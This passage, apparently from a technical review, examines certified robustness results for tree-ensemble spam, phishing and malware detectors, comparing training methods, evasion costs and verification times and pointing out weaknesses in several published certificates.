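A more realistic model of what the attacker can change can reduce the loss. If the attacker can lower a feature by at most l and raise it by at most h, the thresholds on that feature only have to be more than l + h apart. Features that the attacker can't change need no gap. Calzavara and colleagues use the same idea in their spam experiments, where they set gaps according to each feature's standard deviation or apply the condition only to features that are easy to change. A detector can then reuse features that are hard to change freely across its trees,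 while each easily changed feature with no limit on its value can appear in only one tree.

The developer has to choose these limits before training. A model that is large-spread for one budget is also large-spread for every smaller one, so CARVE-GBM can report exact results for every budget up to the chosen one. Above it, attacks on different trees can conflict again. For L-infinity, the sum of the lowest leaves is still a valid bound, but it may fail to certify robust files. If attackers are stronger than expected, the developer has to retrain with wider gaps or go back to a general verifier.

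## What has been certified on spam features

Most of the experiments so far used images, such as handwritten digits, that nobody has a financial reason to disguise. Spammers profit from evading detection, though disguising spam also costs them money. Researchers have computed exact evasion distances on two large spam datasets, one of links posted on Twitter and one of web pages.

### Twitter links and the price of disguising them

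Yizheng Chen and colleagues used a public collection of 422,672 tweets with links, of which 186,526 are spam that leads to malware, scams or phishing pages. They put a random 70% into the training set and kept the other 126,802 for testing.

A spam link usually leads through a chain of redirects to its landing page, and spammers reuse the same servers in many chains. The detector's 25 features describe the chain, the group of chains connected to it through shared addresses, and the account that posted the tweet. For each feature, Chen and colleagues judged how much it would cost a spammer to lower or raise it.

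| Family | Features | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared servers | Domains per landing-page server | High | Negligible |
| Shared servers | Links into the largest redirector; average links into each address; domains per server in the chain | Medium | Negligible |
| Shared servers | How often the chain's steps recur; size and density of the group; shortest chain in the group | Low | Negligible |
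| Geographical and network spread | Total distance the chain travels | High | Negligible |
| Geographical and network spread | Continents; countries | Medium | Negligible |
| Geographical and network spread | IP addresses; domains; top-level domains | Low | Negligible |
| Flexibility | Chain length; steps to the largest redirector; starting links in the group; domains of those links; landing pages; IP addresses per link | Low | Negligible |
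| Flexibility | IP addresses per landing page | Low | High |
| Account | Mentions; hashtags; share of posts with a link | Negligible | Low |
| Account | Number of tweets | Negligible | Medium |

The high ratings mostly reflect the price of "bulletproof" hosting, which spammers rent for their landing pages. A spammer who wants fewer domains on each server has to rent more servers.

A spammer can raise 20 of the 25 features at negligible cost but can lower only four at that cost. This helps the defender because reused servers, long chains and wide geographical spread are signs of spam, so a spammer will often have to lower those features to avoid detection. However, a tree ensemble can also give a lower spam score when a feature rises, so this advantage is not guaranteed.

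The ratings are judgements, and one is inconsistent. Chen and colleagues describe the distance a chain travels as generally outside the attacker's control, yet they rate the difficulty of raising it as negligible. This error makes a certificate more conservative because it overestimates what the attacker can do.

The random split may inflate all the models' scores. Chains in the same group share several feature values, so tweets from one spam campaign can end up in both the training and test sets.

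### Nineteen boxes and three radii

Chen and colleagues turned the cost levels into 19 training boxes and trained one boosted ensemble for each, using their greedy method for scoring splits. The boxes belong to four families, each of which assigns its own costs to the attacker's feature changes. Within a family, the boxes' widths keep the same proportions.

| Family | Models | Widths in the smallest box (negligible, low, medium, high) | Attacker's price per unit of change |
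|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1–M5 | 8%, 4%, 2%, 0% | 1, 2, 4, infinite |
| 2 | M6–M9 | 9%, 6%, 3%, 3% | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| 3 | M10–M15 | 4%, 4%, 2%, 0% | 1, 1, 2, infinite |
| 4 | M16–M19 | 6%, 3%, 3%, 0% | 1, 2, 2, infinite |

Prices are supposed to be inversely proportional to widths, so the second price in family 2 should be 1.5. The family's listed price for low-cost features is therefore slightly too high.

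For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained one regular model and three models (C1 to C3) using the older four-case method with a single L-infinity radius for all features. They then attacked every model with the exact integer program to find the lowest total cost of evading it under each of the four lists. The table gives the averages for the regular model, the three baselines and seven of the 19 cost-aware models. "Spam caught" is the detection rate when the decision threshold allows 1% false positives.

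| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Spam caught | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 | Cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 99.38% | 0.89% | 99.7% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| C1, radius 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 81.8% | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| C2, radius 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 79.1% | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| C3, radius 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 69.3% | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
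| M1 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 96.1% | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 79.5% | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| M5 | 93.85% | 9.62% | 69.1% | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 91.6% | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| M10 | 98.51% | 1.84% | 97.2% | 0.087 | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| M13 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 77.5% | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| M19 | 96.48% | 4.75% | 73.0% | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

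The paper's main claim is that cost-aware training multiplies the cost of evasion by 10.6. This figure compares M2's evasion cost of 0.106 with the regular model's 0.010 under the first price list. The arithmetic is right, but two baselines, C2 and C3, are harder to evade, at 13.3 and 15.6 times the regular model's cost under the same prices. Both have higher evasion costs than all 19 cost-aware models on all four price lists. M13, another cost-aware model, also does slightly better than M2 on the first list.

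The drawback is that C2 and C3 raise more false alarms. Of the 71,070 benign links in the test set, the regular model wrongly flags about 630, M2 about 2,900 and C3 about 8,500. Cost-aware training therefore offers a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms. The clearest evidence is M6, which is more accurate than C1, raises less than half as many false alarms and costs more to evade on every price list.

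M6 also looks like a better choice than M2. It does 0.002 worse on the first price list but better on the other three, and it has far fewer false positives. M1 has 93% of M2's cost on the first list and half its false positives, but it is weaker on the other lists.

Some of the advantage over the baselines may not come from the cost model. C1 to C3 differ from the cost-aware models in both the shape of the allowed set and the method for scoring splits, and the study has no model that combines the greedy method with a single radius. It also has no baseline with a radius below 0.03, so it doesn't show whether a smaller radius would have matched M1 or M10 at around 2% false positives.

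The comparison with the regular model has a similar problem, because that model has 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8, while all the robust models have 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24. Einziger and colleagues found deeper trees less robust on handwritten digits, so the extra size probably doesn't explain the improvement, but confirming this would require a regular model of the same size.

At 1% false positives, the regular model catches 99.7% of spam and M2 catches 79.5%. Missing a fifth of ordinary spam is a large sacrifice for making the rest harder to disguise. The evasion costs in the table don't apply at this stricter setting, because M2 would need a higher decision threshold to get down to 1% false positives. That would make evasion easier, but the study doesn't report by how much.

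### Why bigger boxes did not help

Training with a wider box, which describes a stronger attacker, did not always make the model more robust. In family 1, the evasion cost rose from 0.099 to 0.106 when the largest width grew from 8% to 12%, then fell to 0.064, 0.043 and 0.034 at widths of 20%, 28% and 32%. It fell with every increase in width in family 2, went up and down in family 3, and rose or held steady only in family 4. This is probably because most links can cross most split thresholds in a very wide box, so nearly every split looks useless in the worst case and the trainer has little basis for choosing between them.

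The average costs also limit how many links could be safe throughout the box a model trained on. In M5's box, moving one feature to its limit costs 0.32, whether the change is 32% at a price of 1, 16% at a price of 2 or 8% at a price of 4. A link that is safe throughout the box must therefore cost at least 0.32 to disguise. Since the average cost is 0.034, at most about 11% of the attacked links can reach 0.32. For M2, the same calculation gives a limit of 88%.

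These are only upper limits. Chen and colleagues report average costs, not the share of links that are safe for a stated box or budget, so the study doesn't give a certified accuracy. They also don't say how many links they attacked or whether all of them were spam.

### What a cost of 0.106 buys

If the longest redirect chain in the data has 20 steps, each step is worth 0.05 after scaling to between 0 and 1. The first list assigns a cost of 2 per unit to shortening a chain, so removing one step has a cost of 0.10. M2's average evasion cost is therefore equivalent to removing about one step, and the regular model's average of 0.010 is equivalent to removing a tenth of a step.

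Counts can change only in whole steps, but the integer program treats them as continuous. The trainer places split thresholds halfway between neighbouring values, so the program can cross a threshold by moving a count just past the halfway point, and it measures a change of one whole step as about half a step. Restricting counts to whole numbers would increase some of the changes needed for evasion, but the reported figures are still valid lower bounds.

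By contrast, the assigned costs are too high for the easiest changes. A spammer can delete every hashtag with almost no effort, yet this change is assigned a cost of 1 per unit, half that of a low-cost change. A model can therefore have a high average evasion cost and still fail against someone who changes the account features freely.

### Bounding the score instead of the verdict

Calzavara and colleagues tested this kind of attacker on a dataset of Twitter accounts and on the same Twitter links, using half of the original test set for the links. Four of the 25 link features, presumably the four account features, count as low-cost, as do eight of the 15 features in the accounts dataset. In two of the three properties they verified, the attacker can set low-cost features to any value. They trained a separate large-spread boosted ensemble for each property. Exact verification of these ensembles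 is fast because their split thresholds are restricted.

| Property | What it guarantees for one input | Accuracy on accounts | Accuracy on links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Changing any one low-cost feature to any value moves the score by at most a constant *c* | 95% | 97% |
| Maximum score decrease | Changing all low-cost features to any values lowers the score by at most a fixed amount | 94% | 99% |
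| Small neighbourhood | Moving every feature by at most ε standard deviations moves the score by at most *c* × ε | 93% | 99% |

Every test input satisfied every property. Verification took at most 12 seconds for the 63,401 links and three seconds for the 4,000 accounts. Accuracy was at most two percentage points below that of the best ordinary boosted ensemble.

Even when the result here is 100%, some spam links might evade detection. Suppose the low-cost features can lower a score by at most 2, and the detector flags scores above 0. A spam link that scores 2.5 stays flagged, but one that scores 1.5 might evade detection without violating the property. Any model would pass with a large enough constant. Calzavara and colleagues took their constants from earlier work and didn't report how many spam links score high enough to be certain to stay flagged.

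They could have obtained that number with almost no extra computation, because their verifier already calculates the largest possible drop in score for each input.

### Web pages and very small radii

Webspam contains 350,000 web pages with 254 features each. Hongge Chen and colleagues trained two boosted ensembles on it, each with 100 trees of depth 8. They used regular training for one and the four-case method with an L-infinity radius of 0.05 for the other. The table shows average distances and times per page.

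| | Regular | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Distance found by an attack | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| Exact minimal distance | 0.00076 | 0.015 |
| Multi-level verifier's lower bound | 0.0005 | 0.011 |
| Linear program's lower bound | 0.0002 | 0.0024 |
| Time for the exact distance | 47.2 s | 83.7 s |
| Time for the multi-level bound | 0.40 s | 0.35 s |

Robust training increased the exact distance by a factor of about 20 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The attack alone would have shown little of this improvement, because the distance it found rose only by a factor of 1.8. Its average distance for the regular model was 0.027, which is more than the robust model's exact distance of 0.015. The multi-level verifier was enough to show that the training worked, because its lower bound for the robust model is 14 times the regular model's exact distance. It took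 well under a second per page.

The robust model's average minimal distance was 0.015, still far below its training radius. With that average, at most 30% of pages can have a minimal distance of 0.05 or more.

The large-spread experiments used even smaller budgets. The next table compares ensembles of 101 trees under L-infinity attacks. Each cell shows accuracy without an attack, then certified accuracy.

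| Radius | Ordinary forest | Large-spread forest | Large-spread boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 94% → 88% | 91% → 90% | 98% → 97% |
| 0.0004 | 94% → 85% | 89% → 86% | 98% → 97% |
| 0.0006 | 94% → 81% | 85% → 82% | 97% → 96% |

At the largest radius, the large-spread forest loses nine points of ordinary accuracy and gains one point of certified accuracy. It misclassifies 15% of pages without an attack, and the attack adds only another 3%. A smaller large-spread forest, with 25 trees of depth 4, had higher ordinary accuracy (89%) and certified accuracy (85%).

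*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* traces part of the forest's lost accuracy to its choice of features. Ordinary forests give some weight to features that are zero on most pages, while large-spread forests tend to use features whose values vary widely. Small changes to these features rarely cross a threshold, which may also explain why the type of attack hardly affects accuracy. At a budget of 0.0006, certified accuracy was 82% for L-infinity and 83% for both L1 and L2.

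Calzavara and colleagues also compared the most accurate boosted models they could train with and without the large-spread restriction. Results are given as a range when some pages were still undecided after ten seconds each.

| Norm and budget | Ordinary boosted trees | Large-spread boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.0004 | 99% → 82–98% | 99% → 97% |
| L-infinity, 0.0006 | 99% → 71–97% | 99% → 97% |
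| L-infinity, 0.0008 | 99% → 61–97% | 99% → 96% |
| L0, 1 feature | 99% → no useful estimate | 96% → 91% |
| L0, 2 features | 99% → no useful estimate | 96% → 86% |
| L0, 3 features | 99% → no useful estimate | 96% → 79% |
| L1, 0.002 | 99% → no useful estimate | 97% → 95% |
| L1, 0.003 | 99% → no useful estimate | 96% → 93% |
| L1, 0.004 | 99% → no useful estimate | 96% → 89% |

The ordinary model may be as robust as the large-spread one under L-infinity attacks, but the general verifier couldn't prove it. Under L0 attacks, the integer program ran out of time on more than 90% of pages. In a separate speed test on 500 pages with models of equal size, verification at a radius of 0.0008 took 2,142 seconds for the ordinary model and 4 seconds for the large-spread one.

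The L0 results cover the strongest attacker in the table. For 79% of pages, no change to any three of the 254 features, however large, leads to a wrong verdict. But about 70% of the pages belong to one class, so a detector that always predicts that class would have a certified accuracy of 70% against any attack. Judging a spam filter requires the certified accuracy on spam pages alone, which neither large-spread paper reports.

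### Radii in feature units

A radius of 0.0006 is 0.06% of a feature's range. If a feature counts how often some character appears on a page and the highest count in the data is 5,000, the certificates cover these changes:

| Radius | Where it comes from | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Smallest large-spread budget | 1 |
| 0.0006 | Largest budget tested on forests | 3 |
| 0.00076 | Regular model's average distance | 3.8 |
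| 0.015 | Robust model's average distance | 75 |

If the highest count is 1,000, a radius of 0.0006 allows a change of 0.6. Counts on a real page change only by whole numbers, so for this feature the certificate covers only the original value. The same radius covers half as much of the range if a feature is scaled from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. All three papers took the data from LIBSVM, a software library whose dataset collection uses one of these two scales for most features.

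*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* chose these budgets because models trained on Webspam would be "too fragile to be usable" under larger ones. The budgets therefore reflect what ordinary models can withstand, and the paper doesn't connect them to anything a spammer does. Hongge Chen and colleagues' robust model has an average distance 25 times as large as 0.0006, so the fragility isn't inherent in the data.

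Radii also can't be compared directly between datasets. Vos and Verwer's robust tree for the Spambase emails stayed mostly accurate under shifts of 0.1, more than 160 times the largest perturbation budget for forests on Webspam. This ratio doesn't mean the email filter is 160 times as hard to evade, because the two datasets have different features with different distributions.

### Phishing sites

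Some phishing detectors avoid the problem of scale because each feature has only a few possible values. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) studied 11,055 websites with 30 features, each with three possible values. Its attack model penalizes each change and allows changes in only one direction.

With so few values, it is easy to search exactly for evasions that need only a few edits. Even if changes could go in both directions, a site would have only 60 possible one-feature edits and 1,740 two-feature edits, and a program could try them all without an integer-programming solver.

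Logistic regression, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees separated phishing sites from legitimate ones well, with areas under the ROC curve of at least 0.979. They were also about equally easy to evade, with a median minimum evasion cost of 2 for every type of model. Over 80% of the lowest-cost evasions relied on three low-cost features. Removing features helped only when it eliminated all the main low-cost changes.

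The paper concludes that the economics of the features matter more than the complexity of the model. It argues that if some share of detected phishing sites can evade detection through a single change at the lowest price, no classifier can raise the evasion cost for that share unless the features or their prices change.

Whether a change evades detection depends on the classifier, though, so retraining it to also flag the edited sites could block some of these routes. This fails when legitimate sites have exactly the same feature values as the edited ones, because Vos and Verwer's limit on accuracy under attack then applies.

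## What has been certified on malware features

REWEMA is the only malware dataset on which the studies so far have verified tree ensembles. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* used it to compare ordinary voting forests with large-spread ones, whose split thresholds are far enough apart for fast exact verification. REWEMA has 6,271 files, half malicious and half benign, with 630 features each. The test set was 30% of the files, or about 1,880.

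### Accuracy and robustness on REWEMA

Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then certified accuracy against an L-infinity attacker.

| Radius | Forest | Ordinary | Large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25 trees of depth 4 | 88% → 85% | 88% → 87% |
| 0.005 | 101 trees of depth 6 | 98% → 88% | 89% → 89% |
| 0.010 | 25 trees of depth 4 | 88% → 83% | 88% → 87% |
| 0.010 | 101 trees of depth 6 | 98% → 86% | 89% → 88% |
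| 0.015 | 25 trees of depth 4 | 88% → 83% | 88% → 85% |
| 0.015 | 101 trees of depth 6 | 98% → 78% | 88% → 88% |

For the larger forests, the restriction lowers accuracy by nine points at the smallest radius and raises certified accuracy by one point. At the largest radius, it lowers accuracy by ten points and raises certified accuracy by ten. With 1,880 test files, a share near 88% has a sampling margin of about 1.5 points, so the one-point gain could be due to chance.

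Even the ten-for-ten exchange, at the largest radius, reduces total errors only if attackers disguise more than half of all files, assuming the disguised files are a random sample. The ordinary forest misclassifies 2% of files without an attack and 22% if attackers disguise all of them as well as they can, while the large-spread forest misclassifies 12% in both cases. At the smallest radius, the share of disguised files must exceed 90%. All these figures also count benign files that a small change would cause to be classified as malicious, which is no use to a malware author. The paper doesn't report results for malicious files alone, which would be a better guide.

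Going from 25 shallow trees to 101 deeper ones raises an ordinary forest's accuracy from 88% to 98%, but a forest restricted to large spread stays at 88% or 89%.

Verification didn't require the restriction on thresholds either. The general verifier SILVA had a limit of one second per file for the ordinary forests, and the REWEMA results have no uncertainty range, so it must have reached an answer for all or nearly all the files. An analyst could have trained a forest on REWEMA with a robust method such as GROOT, which doesn't restrict the thresholds, and still verified it exactly. The paper doesn't include a comparison with such a forest.

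### What a change of 0.015 covers

The paper uses the same three radii for images of digits and clothing. On an image, a radius of 0.015 is about four grey levels out of 255. Its meaning for a malware feature depends on the feature's type and scale.

The paper's REWEMA dataset came from Kaggle. REJAFADA, a dataset of Java programs described in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, is stored under a GitHub account named "rewema", so the two may have a common origin. REJAFADA's features record what each program did in a sandbox, but REWEMA's may come from a different kind of analysis.

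REWEMA has both numerical features and categorical or ordinal ones, whose values are classes or ranks. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.015 allows these changes:

| Feature | Smallest real change | Change within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | None |
| Rank with 11 levels | 0.1 | None |
| Count with a maximum of 50 | 0.02 | None |
| Count with a maximum of 1,000 | 0.001 | Up to 15 |

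If the features are in their original units, no whole-number feature can change at all.

The features each forest relies on help explain why attacks hardly affect the large-spread forests. In the paper's measurements, the ordinary forests gave significant weight to a few numerical features, while the large-spread forests favoured some categorical and ordinal ones. The large-spread condition barely restricts the trees on a yes-or-no feature, because any threshold between 0 and 1 separates "no" from "yes". Up to 33 trees can therefore split on the same feature with thresholds more than 0.03 apart, and an attacker with a budget of 0.015 can't cross any of them. The condition is more restrictive on numerical features, where moving a threshold changes which files go left.

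The type of attack makes little difference for the same reason. At a budget of 0.015, the larger of the large-spread forests has a certified accuracy of 88% against L1, L2 and L-infinity attackers. If the forest relies mostly on features that none of these attackers can change, all three can do little to alter its predictions.

But a malware author may be able to change those features. If a yes-or-no feature records whether a program uses some library, adding the library moves the feature by 1, which is 67 times the largest radius, so the 88% result doesn't cover that edit. An L0 test would show how much the forest depends on such features, but the paper has no L0 results for REWEMA.

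### Is EMBER too large to verify?

REWEMA has far fewer files than EMBER, but the difficulty of verification depends more on the size of the model than on the number of files. An integer program needs up to one binary variable per split. The original EMBER baseline from Anderson and Roth has at most 3,000 splits. The EMBER2024 model from Joyce and colleagues has up to 500 trees with 63 splits each, or 31,500 splits in total. *SOREL-20M* (2020), which introduced a dataset of 20 million files, set the same limits for its LightGBM baseline, although training could stop early.

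The table compares the two EMBER models with ensembles for which researchers have computed exact results.

| Ensemble | Trees | Limit per tree | Maximum splits | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER baseline, 2018 | 100 | 31 leaves | 3,000 | 2,351 |
| EMBER2024 model | 500 | 64 leaves | 31,500 | 2,568 |
| REWEMA forests | 101 | Depth 6 | 6,363 | 630 |
| Kantchelian and colleagues' boosted trees for digits | 1,000 | Depth 4 | 15,000 | 784 |
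| Hongge Chen and colleagues' boosted trees for web spam | 100 | Depth 8 | 25,500 | 254 |

The comparison slightly overstates the relative size of the verified ensembles. LightGBM keeps splitting leaves until it reaches the leaf limit or runs out of useful splits, so a model trained on hundreds of thousands of files probably comes close to its maximum size. Trees with only a depth limit often have far fewer splits than the limit allows, because many branches end early.

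Still, the 2018 baseline has fewer than half as many splits as the REWEMA forests could have, and the EMBER2024 model has only about a quarter more splits than the web spam model could have. Exact search on the web spam model took 47 seconds per page on average, and at that speed 1,000 malware files would take 13 hours. If EMBER were as hard as the physics dataset HIGGS, where exact search took 68 minutes per input, 1,000 files would take 47 days on one machine. The multi-level bounding verifier took 0.40 seconds per web page, so at that speed it would take about seven minutes for 1,000 files.

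These times are for L-infinity attackers, and the search stayed mostly among nearby leaves. Attacker strength is a bigger obstacle to verification than the number of splits. When Calzavara and colleagues let an attacker change one to three web spam features by any amount, the integer program exceeded its ten-second limit on more than 90% of pages. They had chosen that model from candidates with up to 500 trees and between 16 and 256 leaves per tree, a range that includes the EMBER2024 settings. An ordinary model of the same size as their large-spread one was much easier to verify, averaging 1.8 seconds per page over 500 pages. A realistic attacker on EMBER could change far more than three features.

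A large-spread version of EMBER's baseline would be quick to verify, but it might need to be smaller. Against an L0 attacker, the large-spread condition means that no two trees can share a feature. If every split in a tree used a different feature, the 2018 features would allow 78 trees of 31 leaves, and the EMBER2024 features only 40 trees of 64 leaves. More trees could fit if each tree split repeatedly on the same features.

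Nobody appears to have published an exact or bounded robustness result for a tree ensemble on EMBER features in 2025 or 2026. Older papers may contain one, as may papers on other malware datasets, such as BODMAS (Windows) or Drebin (Android). Computing time is unlikely to be the only reason for the gap, since a bounding verifier could at least be tried on the published models with a small radius. However, a certificate for a small radius would be weak evidence of robustness to real edits, and specifying a realistic set of allowed changes to thousands of linked features takes much more work.

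### Trees on EMBER features under attack

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, reject small radii for malware. A forged bank logo in a spam message has to look right to the reader, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so an attacker can change them as much as necessary, provided the program still works. This is a strong objection to the REWEMA radii, but not to every certificate, because an allowed set can let some features take any value while limiting others.

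Gimenez and colleagues tested several detectors by modifying real programs. They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign files, then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had flagged. Each attack preserved the program's behaviour, used only the detector's output, and was limited to 60 seconds per file. The researchers used EMBER's features and a list of 40 features they had chosen to be hard to manipulate, such as the number of sections and signs of a removed signature.

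The table shows the area under the ROC curve, followed by the share of the 200 files that stayed flagged under all eight attacks.

| Model | EMBER features | 40 chosen features |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2%, 81.0% | 94.6%, 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5%, 75.0% | 92.3%, 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7%, 73.5% | 76.2%, 100% |

With EMBER's features, a quarter of the malicious files evaded the ordinary boosted trees. The 40 chosen features stopped nearly all the attacks but reduced the area under the curve from 97.5% to 92.3%.

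Of these six results, only the monotone model's comes with a proof. The model's score can never fall when features rise, so if the attacker can only raise the 40 features, every file the model flags will stay flagged, however large the changes are. The proof assumes an attacker without the malware's source code, who can add to a program but can't easily remove imports or sections. This guarantee is much stronger than a certificate for a small radius, but the model's area under the curve is only 76.2%.

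The proof doesn't apply to EMBER's features, some of which an attacker can lower just by adding content. The monotone model did no better on EMBER than the ordinary model.

Gimenez and colleagues then added 1,033 modified malicious files to each defence's training data. This raised robustness to about 95% for models using EMBER features, and both the random forest and the ordinary boosted trees had an area under the curve of 97.6%. The added files did not reduce ordinary performance, which makes this approach attractive in practice.

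A second defence removed every EMBER feature whose value had decreased in any of the modified files. No attack then succeeded against the random forest or the boosted trees, whose areas under the curve were 95.2% and 93.8%. These models aren't monotone, so the test doesn't prove that they are robust. Even for the same eight attacks, zero evasions in 200 files is compatible with a true evasion rate of about 1.5%. Different attacks, or the same ones given more time, could succeed more often.

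The 100% result for monotone trees on the 40 chosen features, by contrast, rests on a proof, so the attacks could only have exposed an error in its assumptions, such as a feature that an attacker can lower when the proof assumes they can't.

### Smoothing a LightGBM detector

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to certifying a tree ensemble on EMBER features. Like the smoothed stumps described earlier, its detector votes over altered copies of each file's features. The base model is a LightGBM ensemble of 100 trees that uses the 2,381 features of EMBER's second version.

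The detector divides the features into groups of about 50. To make an altered copy, it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. It classifies 50 copies and returns the majority verdict. The training data includes similarly altered copies of malicious files.

To certify a verdict, Giri and colleagues estimate a lower bound p on the probability that a random copy gets that verdict. They use the Wilson score interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, with 99.9% confidence. The usual formula for Gaussian smoothing then gives a certified L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level. A file needs about 37 of the 50 votes to get any radius, and at a noise level of 0.3 a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most about 0.3.

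The guarantee would be probabilistic even if everything else were correct. At 99.9% confidence, about five of the roughly 5,300 malicious test files could receive wrong certificates by chance.

A more serious problem is that the formula is valid only if every feature in every copy gets Gaussian noise. Here, only about 8% of features do (10% of the 80% that remain), and 72% pass through unchanged.

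A detector with a single split shows how the formula can fail. Suppose it flags files whose value on one feature is at most 0.50, and a malicious file has a value of 0.49. The detector flags every copy in which the feature is zero or unchanged, and about half of those in which it is noisy. In total it flags 96% of copies, or about 48 votes out of 50, for which the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. If an attacker raises the value to 0.51, the detector stops flagging the copies in which the feature is unchanged, and the share it flags falls to about 24%. The verdict therefore flips after a change of 0.02, even though the formula certified it against changes of 0.2.

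The published radii are therefore not valid certificates for the method as described. They might still be useful for ranking files by how stable the verdicts are. Giri and colleagues plot a radius for each file but don't report certified accuracy at any radius.

Setting groups to zero could support a valid guarantee without any noise, because copies without a given group stay the same when an attacker changes that group. Since the detector keeps 80% of groups, an attacker who changes one group can affect up to 80% of the votes, enough to overturn any majority. If it kept only 20%, changing one group could affect at most 20% of the votes. A verdict with 90% of the votes would then keep at least 70%, even if the attacker set all 50 features in that group to any values. The exact share of votes would still have to be computed or bounded, and a detector that uses only a fifth of its features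 at a time might be much less accurate.

The features' different scales are another difficulty, and Giri and colleagues don't mention rescaling them. In EMBER's original units, noise of 0.3 is negligible for a file size in bytes but much larger than a byte frequency, which averages 1/256. Adding one import would raise the import count by 1, more than three times the largest radius at that noise level.

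The tests with altered inputs are separate from the certificates, and their results look much better:

| Malicious test files | Ordinary model detects | Smoothed model detects |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by PyMetaEngine | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, with noise in 10% of feature groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, with noise in 40% of feature groups | 84.14% | 99.60% |

PyMetaEngine rewrites a program's machine code without changing what the program does. Giri and colleagues conclude that this rewriting significantly degrades the ordinary model, but the first row shows almost no effect. Most of the rewritten files had feature vectors more than 99% similar to those of the originals. The ordinary model's detection rate falls only when the researchers also alter the features directly, and those altered vectors may not correspond to any working program.

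The smoothed model handles this noise well, as expected, because it was trained on similar noise. Random noise is also a weak substitute for an attacker who looks for the most damaging change. An integer program could find the minimal evasion distance for the LightGBM model inside the smoothed detector, but evading that model would not necessarily change the majority vote.
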